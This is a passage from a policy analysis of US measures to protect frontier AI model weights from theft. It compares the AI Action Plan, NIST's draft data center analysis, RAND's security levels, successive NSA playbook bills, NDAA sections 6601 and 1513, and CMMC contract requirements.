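### One attacker, for government data centers

The White House expects agencies to use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, partly because AI is good at processing raw intelligence. It concludes that the data centers running these models must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is roughly RAND's SL5, the level of security meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The wording is more exact than "advanced persistent threat" in NIST's SP 800-172, a term that could include a team of ten people.

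But this is a single target for government facilities, with no lower levels for less dangerous models, and it doesn't cover the data centers where private developers train their models. If the developer from the earlier example licensed its model to an intelligence agency, the agency would store its copy of the weights in a building designed to keep out foreign spies, while the research team could leave its copy on its poorly guarded machine.

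The plan mentions nation-state attackers in the paragraph that explains the goal, but not in the recommended actions. The first action is to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" in collaboration with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers. Officials could therefore write a standard that doesn't mention nation-states and still claim to have followed the recommendation. The second action encourages agencies to adopt classified computing environments.

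In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* applied a similar threat model more widely. It treats data centers that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, with capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders among the likely attackers. This wider scope seems better, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted a model would probably rather attack the company that trained it than a guarded military site.

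### NIST's draft, a year later

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide deck from March, lists the data center standards among the agency's tasks under the plan. As part of that work, NIST held a two-day online workshop in July, announced in NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. Staff from the Pentagon's high-performance computing program chaired several sessions, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026).

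NIST published an initial draft on July 27, 2026, about a year after the plan. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026) starts from NIST's earlier work on securing supercomputers and examines how AI data centers differ. It divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describes 14 kinds of threat or difficulty and six kinds of remedy.

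Several of the threats could lead to weight theft. Insiders, who for Guo and Tomlinson include AI agents, can abuse their access. If a developer trains one model across several sites, an attacker could intercept traffic on the links between them. Each server has a small management processor that lets administrators control it remotely. This processor works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who takes it over can bypass many security tools. On shared machines, graphics memory that is not properly cleared could expose one customer's data to the next.

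The remedies include "zero trust", in which every user and program must keep proving that it has permission, and chips that shield data during processing, even from the data center's operator. Guo and Tomlinson also mention, in one sentence, that some high-security data centers could cap the rate at which data enters and leaves. The diffusion rule would have required such a cap for controlled weights stored abroad.

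The draft falls well short of the standard the White House described. Guo and Tomlinson mention industrial spies and state-sponsored hackers, but they set no security levels and don't specify an attacker that a data center must withstand. They consider it very important to categorize the security needs of raw data, intermediate data and model weights, but propose no categories. They also leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, although several of these are involved in the routes to theft that RAND describes.

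The draft also does not automatically apply to the facilities that prompted it. NIST's guidance covers national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve, and it is voluntary for private companies.

The lawyers' article on Mondaq describes the draft as implementing the plan's call for standards. The draft is more of a first step, since Guo and Tomlinson themselves write that established standards for AI data center security are lacking. The article also notes that the draft's security measures focus more on data center operators than on their tenants or model owners. A frontier developer that rents its computing power would therefore depend on the data center operator for much of its protection. Comments were due by September 25, and no final version is known. A classified standard for intelligence facilities could also exist.

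Eight days after NIST published its draft, RAND released a much more specific document, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which presents a strategy for SL5 facilities that run finished models. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and verifies critical components mathematically. RAND argues that proven technology is enough to build these facilities today, although it considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

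The design limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It suits the government facilities in the plan very well. It would be hard to adapt to the training cluster that holds a developer's newest weights, because hundreds of researchers keep changing the code there.

### Help for developers

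The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies work with leading American developers so that companies can "actively protect AI innovations" from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". Those innovations could include model weights, training methods and trade secrets.

The mention of insiders is useful because most security guidance concentrates on outside hackers. But "malicious cyber actors" could mean a teenager or a foreign spy agency, so a developer can't tell from the phrase how strong its defenses should be. The recommendation has no deadline and doesn't call for any particular document or service. Agencies could brief a company's security staff on hacking groups or send experts to try to steal its weights. Such a test might well find the research team's exposed copy in the earlier example, but the developer could refuse the test, or accept it and still leave the copy where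 it was.

Much of this work would probably happen in private, so public documents are a poor guide to how much the agencies have done. The September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns and the October 2026 practices for AI incidents resemble what the White House had in mind. Both are voluntary, and neither is mainly about stolen weights. Congress has separately ordered the NSA to produce more specific security guidance.

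### Foreign parts, shared warnings and secure design

The recommendation on foreign technology may affect private data centers sooner than the technical standards do. The White House wants the infrastructure behind American AI to be free of hardware, software and services from foreign adversaries. Any rules would likely come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Mondaq reported that by August 2026 agencies were already banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centers. Such bans can block some attacks through the supply chain, but they don't stop bribed employees or hackers with stolen passwords.

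The planned center for threat information would let organizations exchange warnings about attacks on AI systems. A frontier developer could benefit from learning that hackers were exploiting a flaw in software it used, though the warning wouldn't require it to fix the flaw. The White House designed the center for critical infrastructure sectors and didn't specify whether AI developers would belong to it.

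The plan uses "secure by design" mostly to mean protecting AI from manipulated inputs, such as false training data that makes a model unreliable, whereas the term normally means building security into a product from the start. It calls for the Defense Department to keep refining its own AI frameworks and for the Director of National Intelligence to publish an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. These efforts could make the government's AI more dependable without making it harder to steal, because a model that resists manipulated inputs can still be copied.

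### Open weights alongside closed ones

The plan also encourages developers to publish their weights, but leaves the decision to them. The White House argues that open models help startups, researchers and organizations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company, and that American open models could become global standards. The plan recommends giving startups and academics easier access to computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models.

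Supporting open models is compatible with trying to prevent theft if the aim is to let each developer decide whether to publish its weights, even though either publication or theft can put American weights in Chinese hands. A company that publishes a model has judged that wide use is worth more to it than secrecy. Theft takes that decision away from companies that chose to keep their weights secret.

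Guarding a closed model that can help build a biological weapon achieves little if another developer publishes a model with the same ability. The White House set no threshold of danger above which a developer should keep its weights private. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, pointed out that a 2024 Commerce Department report had left room for future restrictions on open weights, and he thought the plan arguably did too. But he agreed that better American open models should be the priority at the time, because Chinese ones were ahead.

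CAISI also tests open models. In February 2026, NIST looked for vendors that could quickly host newly released open models for CAISI to evaluate, Hansen reported for MeriTalk. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Testing a model after its release can reveal a danger, but anyone may have downloaded the weights by then.

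### CAISI's testing agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the Action Plan and instructions from the Commerce Secretary. The earlier partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, so CAISI now had agreements with five companies. The president signed his executive order on voluntary testing four weeks later.

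CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

The announcement includes no security terms for developers. It neither requires them to protect model weights nor cites a security standard, and it describes any product changes as voluntary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton described testing models and assessing safeguards, which mostly concerns preventing misuse. The agreements may include unannounced terms, such as rules for how CAISI staff must handle the models.

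Those terms would matter because a model without safeguards is especially dangerous if stolen. The announcement does not make clear whether CAISI receives the weights or only queries a model on the developer's servers. If it receives the weights, the government has another copy to guard. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might reduce exposure during testing.

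CAISI's results could also help officials decide which models need stronger protection. But CAISI did not announce a rule for making that decision when it announced the agreements, so a developer could receive an alarming result and leave its security unchanged.

A voluntary system also depends on developers trusting the testers with unreleased models. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. NIST still describes the center's agreements as voluntary, so developers are free to become more guarded, and they may do so if they expect political officials to see their models' weaknesses.

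## The AI security playbook, from bill to law

The AI Action Plan encouraged agencies to help developers protect their technology, but it didn't specify what the agencies should produce. A month before its release, four members of the House had proposed a bill that would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems against theft, and to determine which levels of security would need the government's involvement. Congress enacted a much shorter version in December 2025. It requires the NSA to publish guidance against theft by nation-states, but it sets no deadline or security levels and doesn't mention model weights.

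### What the House bill required

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), on June 11, 2025. Under the bill, the NSA's director would develop the playbook through the AI Security Center. Three definitions set its scope:

- "Covered AI technologies" were advanced AI systems that the director thought would pose a grave national security threat if someone stole or acquired them. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement.
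- "Technology theft" meant any unauthorized copying or acquisition of such a system or its components, including model weights, architectures and core algorithmic insights. It covered hacking, insiders, signals that leak from equipment, and the exploitation of public interfaces.
- "Threat actors" were nation-states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of such theft.

The definitions fit frontier developers well. Coverage depended on what a model could do, so a developer could not escape it by training a dangerous model with little computing power. Models built by companies and by the government were treated alike. The definition of attackers was less precise. It excluded amateurs, but "highly resourced" could describe a criminal gang with $1 million or a corporation with $1 billion.

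The playbook had to identify weaknesses in advanced data centers and at the developers, focusing on threats that ordinary computer systems rarely face. It also had to identify which components or knowledge would help a thief make meaningful progress, and set out strategies to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. Two other parts concerned the government's role.

To prepare all this, the bill would have required the NSA to review industry documents on security, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit facilities where developers build AI. In the earlier example, a visiting NSA team might have noticed the research team's poorly guarded copy of the weights. But the bill gave the NSA no power to enter a company's premises, and the company could have ignored the NSA's advice.

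The director would report progress to the House and Senate intelligence committees after 90 days and deliver a final report after 270 days. The playbook could have a classified annex for intelligence assessments, but companies would get an unclassified part with general guidelines and best practices. The final report would also need a public version.

### Levels of security, "if any"

The fourth part of the playbook is the closest any of these texts comes to a graded requirement. The NSA had to identify "the levels of security, if any," at which the government would need to be substantially involved in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.

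At some point, protecting a model may require powers that only a government has. A company can hire good security staff and isolate its servers, but it can't read a foreign spy agency's communications or grant its own employees security clearances. Using RAND's scale, the NSA could have concluded, for example, that developers can reach SL3 alone but need government help to withstand top-priority state operations at SL5. That would have given Congress an official dividing line based on the type of attacker.

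The bill didn't require an answer of that kind, though. It left "levels of security" undefined, so the NSA could have described them by attacker, by potential harm or as lists of controls. The words "if any" also allowed the NSA to conclude that no level required the government's involvement. The levels would have described the government's role, with no rule for deciding which level a particular model needed.

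For the fifth part, the NSA had to analyze how the government would help achieve those levels and describe a hypothetical project to build covered AI "in a highly secure governmental environment". The description had to address protecting model weights, vetting staff and deciding on their clearances, controlling access, countering espionage and responding to emergencies.

Such a plan could have been useful even if nobody built the facility. Developers would have learned from it what security the NSA considers adequate when cost and convenience matter less. It would also have given a future administration a starting point if that administration decided, perhaps after a major theft, that the most dangerous models shouldn't stay in private hands.

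The sponsors seem to have expected some nervousness about this, and added a clause under which nothing in the paragraph on levels could "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". The clause changed little in law, since the bill gave the NSA no regulatory power. Its value was in reassuring companies that identifying a level of security would not oblige them to meet it.

### Small changes in the House intelligence bill

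Congress rarely passes a bill this narrow on its own. The House Intelligence Committee included the playbook in its annual intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee reported the bill to the full House on November 28, 2025. Section 411 reproduces the text of H.R. 3919 almost word for word, including the levels, the hypothetical project and the clause on regulation.

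The committee gave the NSA more time, extending the deadlines for the two reports to 180 days and one year. It also required the director to consult other agencies as appropriate, including the Commerce Department's export office, CAISI, and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense. The consultation requirement was an improvement because those agencies had already written rules and guidance on the same subject.

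The committee slightly weakened the description of the secure project with two edits. It removed contingency and emergency response plans from the list, and it changed "access control procedures" to "network access control procedures", which does not clearly cover physical access to servers. The list's final catch-all for "other strategies" could still cover both the plans and physical access.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had a different plan for the NSA's center. Its July report on its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a section creating a research test-bed where AI companies and researchers could work on security together. The report's summary of the bill lists no playbook or guidance on theft.

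### What the Senate companion dropped and added

Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced a companion to H.R. 3919 on November 19. News coverage still called the product a playbook, but the bill's text refers only to "security guidance" (AGORA, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025). The senators left out the levels of security and the government-run project, and with them the clause ruling out regulation, which then had nothing to apply to.

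Lawmakers added sabotage, so the guidance would also have to address attackers who want to damage or secretly alter a model. They also extended it to the AI supply chain, defined broadly to include models, training data, software frameworks and the computers used for training. This addition was worthwhile because an attacker who planted malicious code in a widely used training framework could compromise several developers at once, but it also gave the NSA much more to cover.

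The Senate bill arguably handled model weights better than the House version. H.R. 3919 mentioned weights in its definition of theft and its description of the hypothetical government project, but didn't require the guidance for companies to cover them. The Senate bill moved most of the security measures listed for the project into that guidance. The NSA would have had to include "procedures to protect model weights", ways to reduce insider threats, network access controls and measures against espionage. Those would have been more useful to a security chief at a private developer than a plan to guard a hypothetical government facility.

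The senators also wanted the NSA to prepare classified materials for briefing service providers. The center's 2024 guidance cites only public sources, and classified briefings could have addressed this problem by telling cleared employees at cloud companies which techniques foreign hackers were using. But the Senate bill limited the NSA's review of industry documents to public ones. Companies' public frameworks tend to describe security goals in general terms, so the NSA would have had to learn the details from interviews and visits.

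### What Congress enacted

Neither bill passed on its own, but Congress included a shorter provision, section 6601, in the annual defense policy act, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The provision became law on December 18, 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). LaHood had introduced his bill 190 days earlier.

Section 6601 adds a task to the list of functions that an earlier law gave the AI Security Center: developing guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". In writing it, the NSA's director must do three things:

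- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on the challenges that are unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage by nation-states;
- identify the parts of the supply chain, or of a model's development and use, that would help such adversaries make progress in AI or compromise AI systems;
- identify strategies for preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from their cyberattacks.

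| | H.R. 3919 | H.R. 5167, section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Nation-states and other highly resourced actors | Same | Same | Nation-states only |
| Sabotage and supply chain | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Levels of security | Identify any that need substantial government involvement | Same | None | None |
| Government-run project | Describe a hypothetical one | Same | None | None |
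| Model weights | In the definition of theft and the project | Same | In the definition of theft and the guidance | Not mentioned |
| Insider threats | In the definition of theft and the project | Same | In the definition of theft and the guidance | Not mentioned |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 days and one year | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Version for the public | Required | Required | Required | Left to the director |
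| Clause ruling out regulation | For the levels only | Same | None | None |

The enacted text follows the Senate bill much more closely than the House one. It keeps the provisions on sabotage and the supply chain, along with much of the Senate's wording, but omits the security levels and the secure project. Congress also dropped the Senate's list of specific protections, the part most useful for guarding model weights.

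The NSA can still write about model weights, and it would be strange if it didn't. Stolen weights would help a rival state make progress in AI, so they fall within the second task. But a document mainly about contaminated training data and insecure suppliers would also comply. The next provision, Section 6602, does mention model weights, as something intelligence agencies should share with one another where practical.

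Congress also omitted the definitions, so Section 6601 applies to "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" without saying which ones qualify. The director therefore has no instruction to concentrate on models that could help someone build a weapon. The House bill covered components that would "meaningfully contribute" to an adversary's progress, while the law covers anything that would "contribute". Almost any part of a modern AI system could meet the lower standard, which makes the list less useful for deciding what to protect first.

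The law refers to "nation-state adversaries," which is more specific than the "malicious cyber actors" in the NSA's 2024 guidance but still includes both minor intelligence services and the most capable ones in the world. The law no longer covers criminal gangs, or insiders who don't work for a foreign state. A researcher who copied the weights to sell them would be outside the guidance, even though RAND's experts considered insiders a significant risk.

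Section 6601 binds only the NSA. AGORA classifies it as applying primarily to the government, and it does not require developers to follow or respond to the guidance. Section 1513 of the act separately covers the security of defense contractors' AI.

Even the NSA's duty is loosely defined. The director "shall publish" the guidance but decides which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it and whether it is classified. A document that reached only a few cleared employees at the largest developers could satisfy the law. A smaller frontier developer might then never learn what the guidance recommends, or that it exists. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how states could steal a model could help them do it. The earlier bills handled this better by requiring a public version and allowing a classified annex.

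### The research center and RAND's levels

Three of the four texts seem to have been written with RAND's work in mind, though none names it. H.R. 3919 and section 411 required the NSA to work with a federally funded research and development center that had studied how to protect AI models from nation-states and other well-resourced attackers. Such a center is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs mainly for a government sponsor. RAND runs several, and its 2024 report is the best-known study of the subject.

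RAND is not a perfect fit. It did its 2026 study of SL3 on its own initiative, funded it with operating income and philanthropic gifts, and ran it in a division separate from its federally funded centers. On a strict reading, the research has to belong to the center itself, so this study would not count. The NSA could probably have found a way to include RAND's researchers anyway, and other organizations might also have qualified.

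The duty to collaborate would have involved people familiar with attacker-based levels while the NSA decided which "levels of security" needed government involvement. They might well have proposed SL1 to SL5 as the starting point. The NSA would not have had to agree, because the duty was only to collaborate and the bill didn't tie its paragraph on levels to the center's research. The NSA might also have had good reasons to change RAND's scale, since it knows more about what the top two classes of attacker can do.

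The Senate bill kept the duty but weakened it. The NSA would also have had to work with relevant national laboratories and university research centers, but the bill no longer included any levels to discuss. Under section 6601, the director "may" collaborate with research entities, companies and other agencies on a voluntary basis, and may provide computing resources for that work. The NSA can therefore base its guidance on RAND's levels, write its own levels or use none.

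RAND has continued independently, publishing its SL3 controls eight months after section 6601 became law. The controls address organized criminals and insiders, the two groups the law leaves out, so the NSA could usefully concentrate on the harder security levels, which are meant to stop state attackers.

### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors of both bills mainly cited competition with China. According to MeriTalk's report on the bill's introduction, LaHood said the Chinese Communist Party was "aggressively targeting" advanced American AI. Two of his cosponsors, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, were the chairman and senior Democrat of the House select committee on China. Moolenaar called AI a strategic asset and said the bill would give national security agencies "the playbook they need" to defend it.

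FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* quotes the senators making a similar case. Young wanted to give the NSA's staff the tools and direction to protect American innovation. Kelly argued more broadly that the military, critical infrastructure and much of the economy increasingly depend on AI, so weaknesses in AI make all of them vulnerable. His reasoning helps explain why the Senate version covers sabotage, since a power company cares more about a tampered model than a copied one.

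These are good arguments for taking theft seriously but weaker ones for a document that nobody has to follow. None of the sponsors' published remarks explains why developers would spend more on security after reading it. The most likely reason is that companies lack information as well as motivation. A developer that wants to keep out Chinese intelligence has to guess at its methods, and the NSA can reduce that guesswork by sharing what it knows.

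The bill met little public opposition. MeriTalk and FedScoop reported no objections, and *Review* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, predicted some bipartisan support in committee. It noted that LaHood and two cosponsors sat on the committee that would consider the bill. Few people had reason to oppose the bill because, as the post also noted, it had no regulatory authority and authorized no new funding.

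The lack of money is still a fair criticism. Visiting developers, interviewing experts and writing intelligence assessments would occupy skilled NSA staff whom the agency also needs for other work. The enacted law sets spending for individual intelligence activities in a classified schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether Congress funded the guidance.

### A year without public guidance

By early December 2026, almost a year after the law took effect, there was no known public document that the NSA had presented as its section 6601 guidance, and no public record of a briefing to Congress about it. The agency may have finished a classified version or be close to publishing an unclassified one.

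Congress did not keep the earlier deadlines, which would have made the delay easier to judge. H.R. 3919 would have required the final report by September 14, 2026. Section 411 would have required a progress report by June 16 and the final report by December 18. Without those deadlines, the NSA has not missed any, and the intelligence committees have to ask for updates on the work.

In the spring, the NSA and allied agencies published advice on adopting AI agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the five kinds of risk that the advice covers, such as agents with too many privileges and poorly configured systems. These are problems for organizations that use agents, and the list has no separate category for stolen models. The incident practices that the center released with NIST and CISA in October are for developers, but NIST presented them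 as progress on the AI Action Plan, ExecutiveGov reported.

The September advisory on distillation comes closest to what Congress ordered. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and routed their queries through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies traced the campaigns from initial access to the removal of data and suggested warning signs, such as usage out of proportion to an account's subscription.

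Congress left out the definitions that would settle whether this advisory counts as guidance on "technology theft by nation-state adversaries." H.R. 3919 listed the exploitation of public interfaces as a form of theft, which would fit distillation well. It is less clear that the attackers count as nation-state adversaries, because the agencies reported only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them. Even if the advisory qualifies, it covers one way of copying a model and leaves out the theft of weights. It does show what a useful section 6601 document could look like: one that describes how a particular state's hackers got into a company, found the weights and moved them out, with the warning signs at each stage.

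### What the fiscal 2027 bill would change

The Senate Intelligence Committee's next annual bill, S. 4615, would give the center more duties but would not strengthen the theft guidance. The version the committee reported on May 20, 2026, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), sets no deadline for the guidance, defines no security levels and does not require developers to protect weights. It is one chamber's draft, and Congress could change it as heavily as it changed the playbook.

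Section 704 revives the research test-bed from the committee's 2025 bill. The center would offer academic and private researchers subsidized access to computing resources for work on AI security, including tests of unreleased commercial models if the vendor agrees. To encourage vendors to take part, the director would have to share guidance based on the tests, which vendors could use voluntarily to reduce security threats to their models or to stop foreign actors from misusing them. This guidance might be more useful than a general document because it would come from examining real models. But the test-bed could also become another place from which to steal an unreleased model, and the bill requires only a "secure environment" without setting a standard for it.

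The drafting suggests that the committee reused old text. Section 704 would direct the NSA to draw on resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked 16 months earlier. It would also give the test-bed the paragraph number that section 6601 gave the theft guidance. The duty to write the guidance would move down a number, but the instructions on what it must contain would still cite the old number and, read literally, would apply to the test-bed. Congress would presumably fix this before passing the bill, but the error gives little reason to think the drafters were paying close attention to section 6601.

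Section 701 looks more promising for developers. The center would have 180 days to set up a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with companies that supply the military or intelligence agencies with AI or critical infrastructure for AI. The text defines participants as US citizens, which doesn't easily fit a corporation. The center could tell a developer that a foreign intelligence service had broken into its network, was extracting its model's capabilities through queries, or was trying to sabotage its training data. The developer could use the information only to detect, prevent or limit such activity.

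A specific warning could help the developer in the earlier example more than another list of best practices. If the NSA learned that foreign hackers had taken over a researcher's account, the company could close the account before the hackers found the copy of the weights. A developer with no defense or intelligence customers would get no such warning through the program, however dangerous its model.

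The committee also prevented the pilot from becoming regulation. Any channel created under it may pass on intelligence but "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. The director may, however, consider a company's cybersecurity when deciding whether it can take part. A developer that wanted the intelligence would therefore have some reason to improve its security, although the bill doesn't specify how good that security must be.

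Section 709, on exports, does cover model weights. At least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export of any American model weights, the Director of National Intelligence would have to give the president and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks. Like the withdrawn diffusion rule, this requirement would apply to weights that a developer wants to send abroad but would not protect the copy it keeps at home.

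## Defense contract requirements for AI security

Section 1513 of the defense act that ordered the NSA's guidance on AI theft requires the Pentagon to write security rules that companies selling it AI would have to follow. Of everything Congress has enacted, this section comes closest to a graded, binding standard for protecting model weights, because it mentions weights and ties the strictness of security to the danger of theft. But it covers only technology the Pentagon acquires and sets no deadline for the rules. No public version of the rules was known as of early December 2026.

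### What the Pentagon must write

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework that applies cybersecurity and physical security standards to the Pentagon's AI. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

Covered technology includes any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, such as source code, model weights, training methods, training data and evaluation software. A covered contractor is any organization that develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology under a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon. The phrase "or other agreement" matters because the Pentagon often buys new technology through special agreements outside the normal procurement rules.

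The framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including:

- insider threats and other risks to and from the Pentagon's workforce;
- risks in the supply chain, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data;
- tampering by adversaries;
- the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data;
- staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The item on insiders mentions only the Pentagon's own workforce, although a developer's engineers usually have much more access to the model weights. The Pentagon could still cover the developer's staff under the item on theft.

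### Security levels without a scale

Congress called for requirements that vary with risk. The framework must provide security "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. It must also prioritize the most capable AI systems that may be of greatest interest to attackers.

Under a further provision, headed "Security levels", the requirements for contractors must be "designed to mitigate" the risks from cyber threat actors. The most stringent requirements must offer "protection that is similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government's classified and military systems.

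The text refers to a most stringent set of requirements, which implies at least one less stringent set, so a single checklist for every model would be hard to reconcile with it. Congress left the Secretary of Defense to decide how many levels there should be and to assign models to them according to the damage a theft could do.

The text is less clear about attackers. One heading reads "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but the sentence below it applies "highly capable" to the AI systems and calls the attackers just "cyber threat actors", which on its own could mean a ransomware gang. The heading and the instruction to use threat reporting suggest that Congress had stronger adversaries in mind, but the text never mentions nation-states or describes an attacker's budget, skill or time. "Mitigate" is also a weaker test than RAND's, since a safeguard that only delays a theft by a week still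 mitigates the risk.

The comparison with national security systems is of only limited help, because that legal category covers systems with different levels of protection, from top-secret intelligence networks to some unclassified systems that are critical to military missions. The strictest protections would be unworkable for a model that also serves the public, because a developer can't keep the model's weights on an isolated classified network and also use them to answer millions of customers over the internet.

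The Pentagon could satisfy section 1513 by adopting something close to RAND's scale, perhaps with SL3 for most models and SL4 for the most dangerous. Or it could write a shorter and a longer list of controls, without describing the attackers that either is meant to stop. The lists would be easier to write and inspect, and would fit better with the NIST publications that Congress told the Pentagon to draw on.

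### Weighing security against speed

Congress attached several instructions that could weaken the requirements. As far as practicable, the Pentagon must tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology and to what the contractor does with it, so a company that only hosts a finished model would have different duties from one that trains it. Where feasible, it must also design any extra requirements for the top tier to work for all its software, with special components for highly capable AI if necessary.

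The Secretary has to consider the benefits and drawbacks for the Pentagon, national security and American technological leadership. In particular, he must weigh the reduction in security risks against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. If isolating a training cluster would delay a developer's next model by three months, for example, the Pentagon would have to count that delay as a harm to the country as well as to the company.

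Counting delay is reasonable, but comparing it with the risk of theft is likely to favor speed. A developer can estimate a three-month delay fairly well, while nobody can say with much confidence how likely a theft is or how much a particular safeguard would reduce that likelihood. Theft also threatens technological leadership, so the instruction could in principle justify strict security for the best models. The outcome depends on how the Pentagon estimates the risk, and Congress didn't prescribe a method.

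### From framework to contract

The framework would bind companies through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the government's general procurement rules. Once the Pentagon amended the DFARS, officials would put a security clause into AI contracts, and developers that signed them would have to comply.

Breaking a security clause in a defense contract can be expensive. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* notes that throughout 2025 the Justice Department kept settling with companies that had accepted defense cybersecurity clauses but hadn't done enough to comply. The law firm expects similar cases in the defense AI market.

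Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of its existing security programs, including CMMC. CMMC has three levels and checks whether contractors protect the unclassified government information they hold.

| CMMC level | What it protects | What the contractor must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not for public release | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
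| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings of military equipment | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor itself for some contracts, an accredited outside assessor for others, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information when it concerns the most critical programs | All of Level 2, plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

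At each CMMC level, a senior company official must also confirm every year that the company still complies. That makes CMMC much stronger on verification than any NIST or NSA guidance.

The levels depend on the information because the program exists to stop the government's sensitive information from leaking through its suppliers. A drawing of a missile part is equally useful to a spy whether it comes from a large manufacturer or a small machine shop, so both have to protect it equally well. The scheme is also easy to run because an official can choose the level based on the information a contract involves, without guessing which foreign agencies might target each supplier. Level 3 takes the attacker into account, since SP 800-172 is designed to counter advanced persistent threats, but the importance of the information still determines who needs it.

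A frontier developer's weights don't fit this scheme. Controlled unclassified information is information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds. A model that a developer trained with its own money on its own data normally doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is. In June 2026 the government proposed a rule for all agencies that would require contractors to safeguard only the controlled information an agency had listed on a form, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). To protect commercial weights through CMMC, the Pentagon would have to add a new basis for assigning levels. Section 1513 provides one, the risk from theft of the technology itself.

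### A model sold to the Pentagon

Suppose the developer from the earlier example sells its model to the Pentagon. Military users run one copy in a classified government cloud. The developer adapts another copy in a separate environment, using sensitive but unclassified military documents. It also continues to serve the model to the public and to train its successor.

| System | Would CMMC cover it today? | Would section 1513 cover it? |
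|---|---|---|
| Government cloud with the Pentagon's copy | No, separate rules for classified systems apply | Yes |
| Environment for adapting the model to military documents | Yes, probably at Level 2 | Yes |
| Commercial servers and training cluster with the original weights | No | Probably, but the Pentagon could decide otherwise |
| The research team's poorly guarded copy | No | Same as above |
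| The next model, still in training and not yet sold | No | No |

The requirements also seem to cover the commercial cluster, though this is less clear-cut. The definition includes model weights and every component involved in developing a system the Pentagon has acquired. That includes the original weights on the cluster, because the military version came from them. The procurement rules must also apply to technology that a contractor has "developed, deployed, stored, or hosted", which would be odd wording if Congress cared only about the delivered copy. Protecting only that copy would also achieve little, because a thief who took the research team's copy would have almost the same model.

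But the developer could reasonably argue that the requirements shouldn't cover its commercial cluster. Congress wrote section 1513 to reduce risks to the Pentagon "from the use of such technologies", and theft of a commercial copy might not affect the military's use of the model. The instruction to tailor the requirements narrowly supports this argument, as does the link to CMMC, which covers only the parts of a company's network that hold or protect government information. If the Pentagon copied that approach, the commercial cluster would be exempt.

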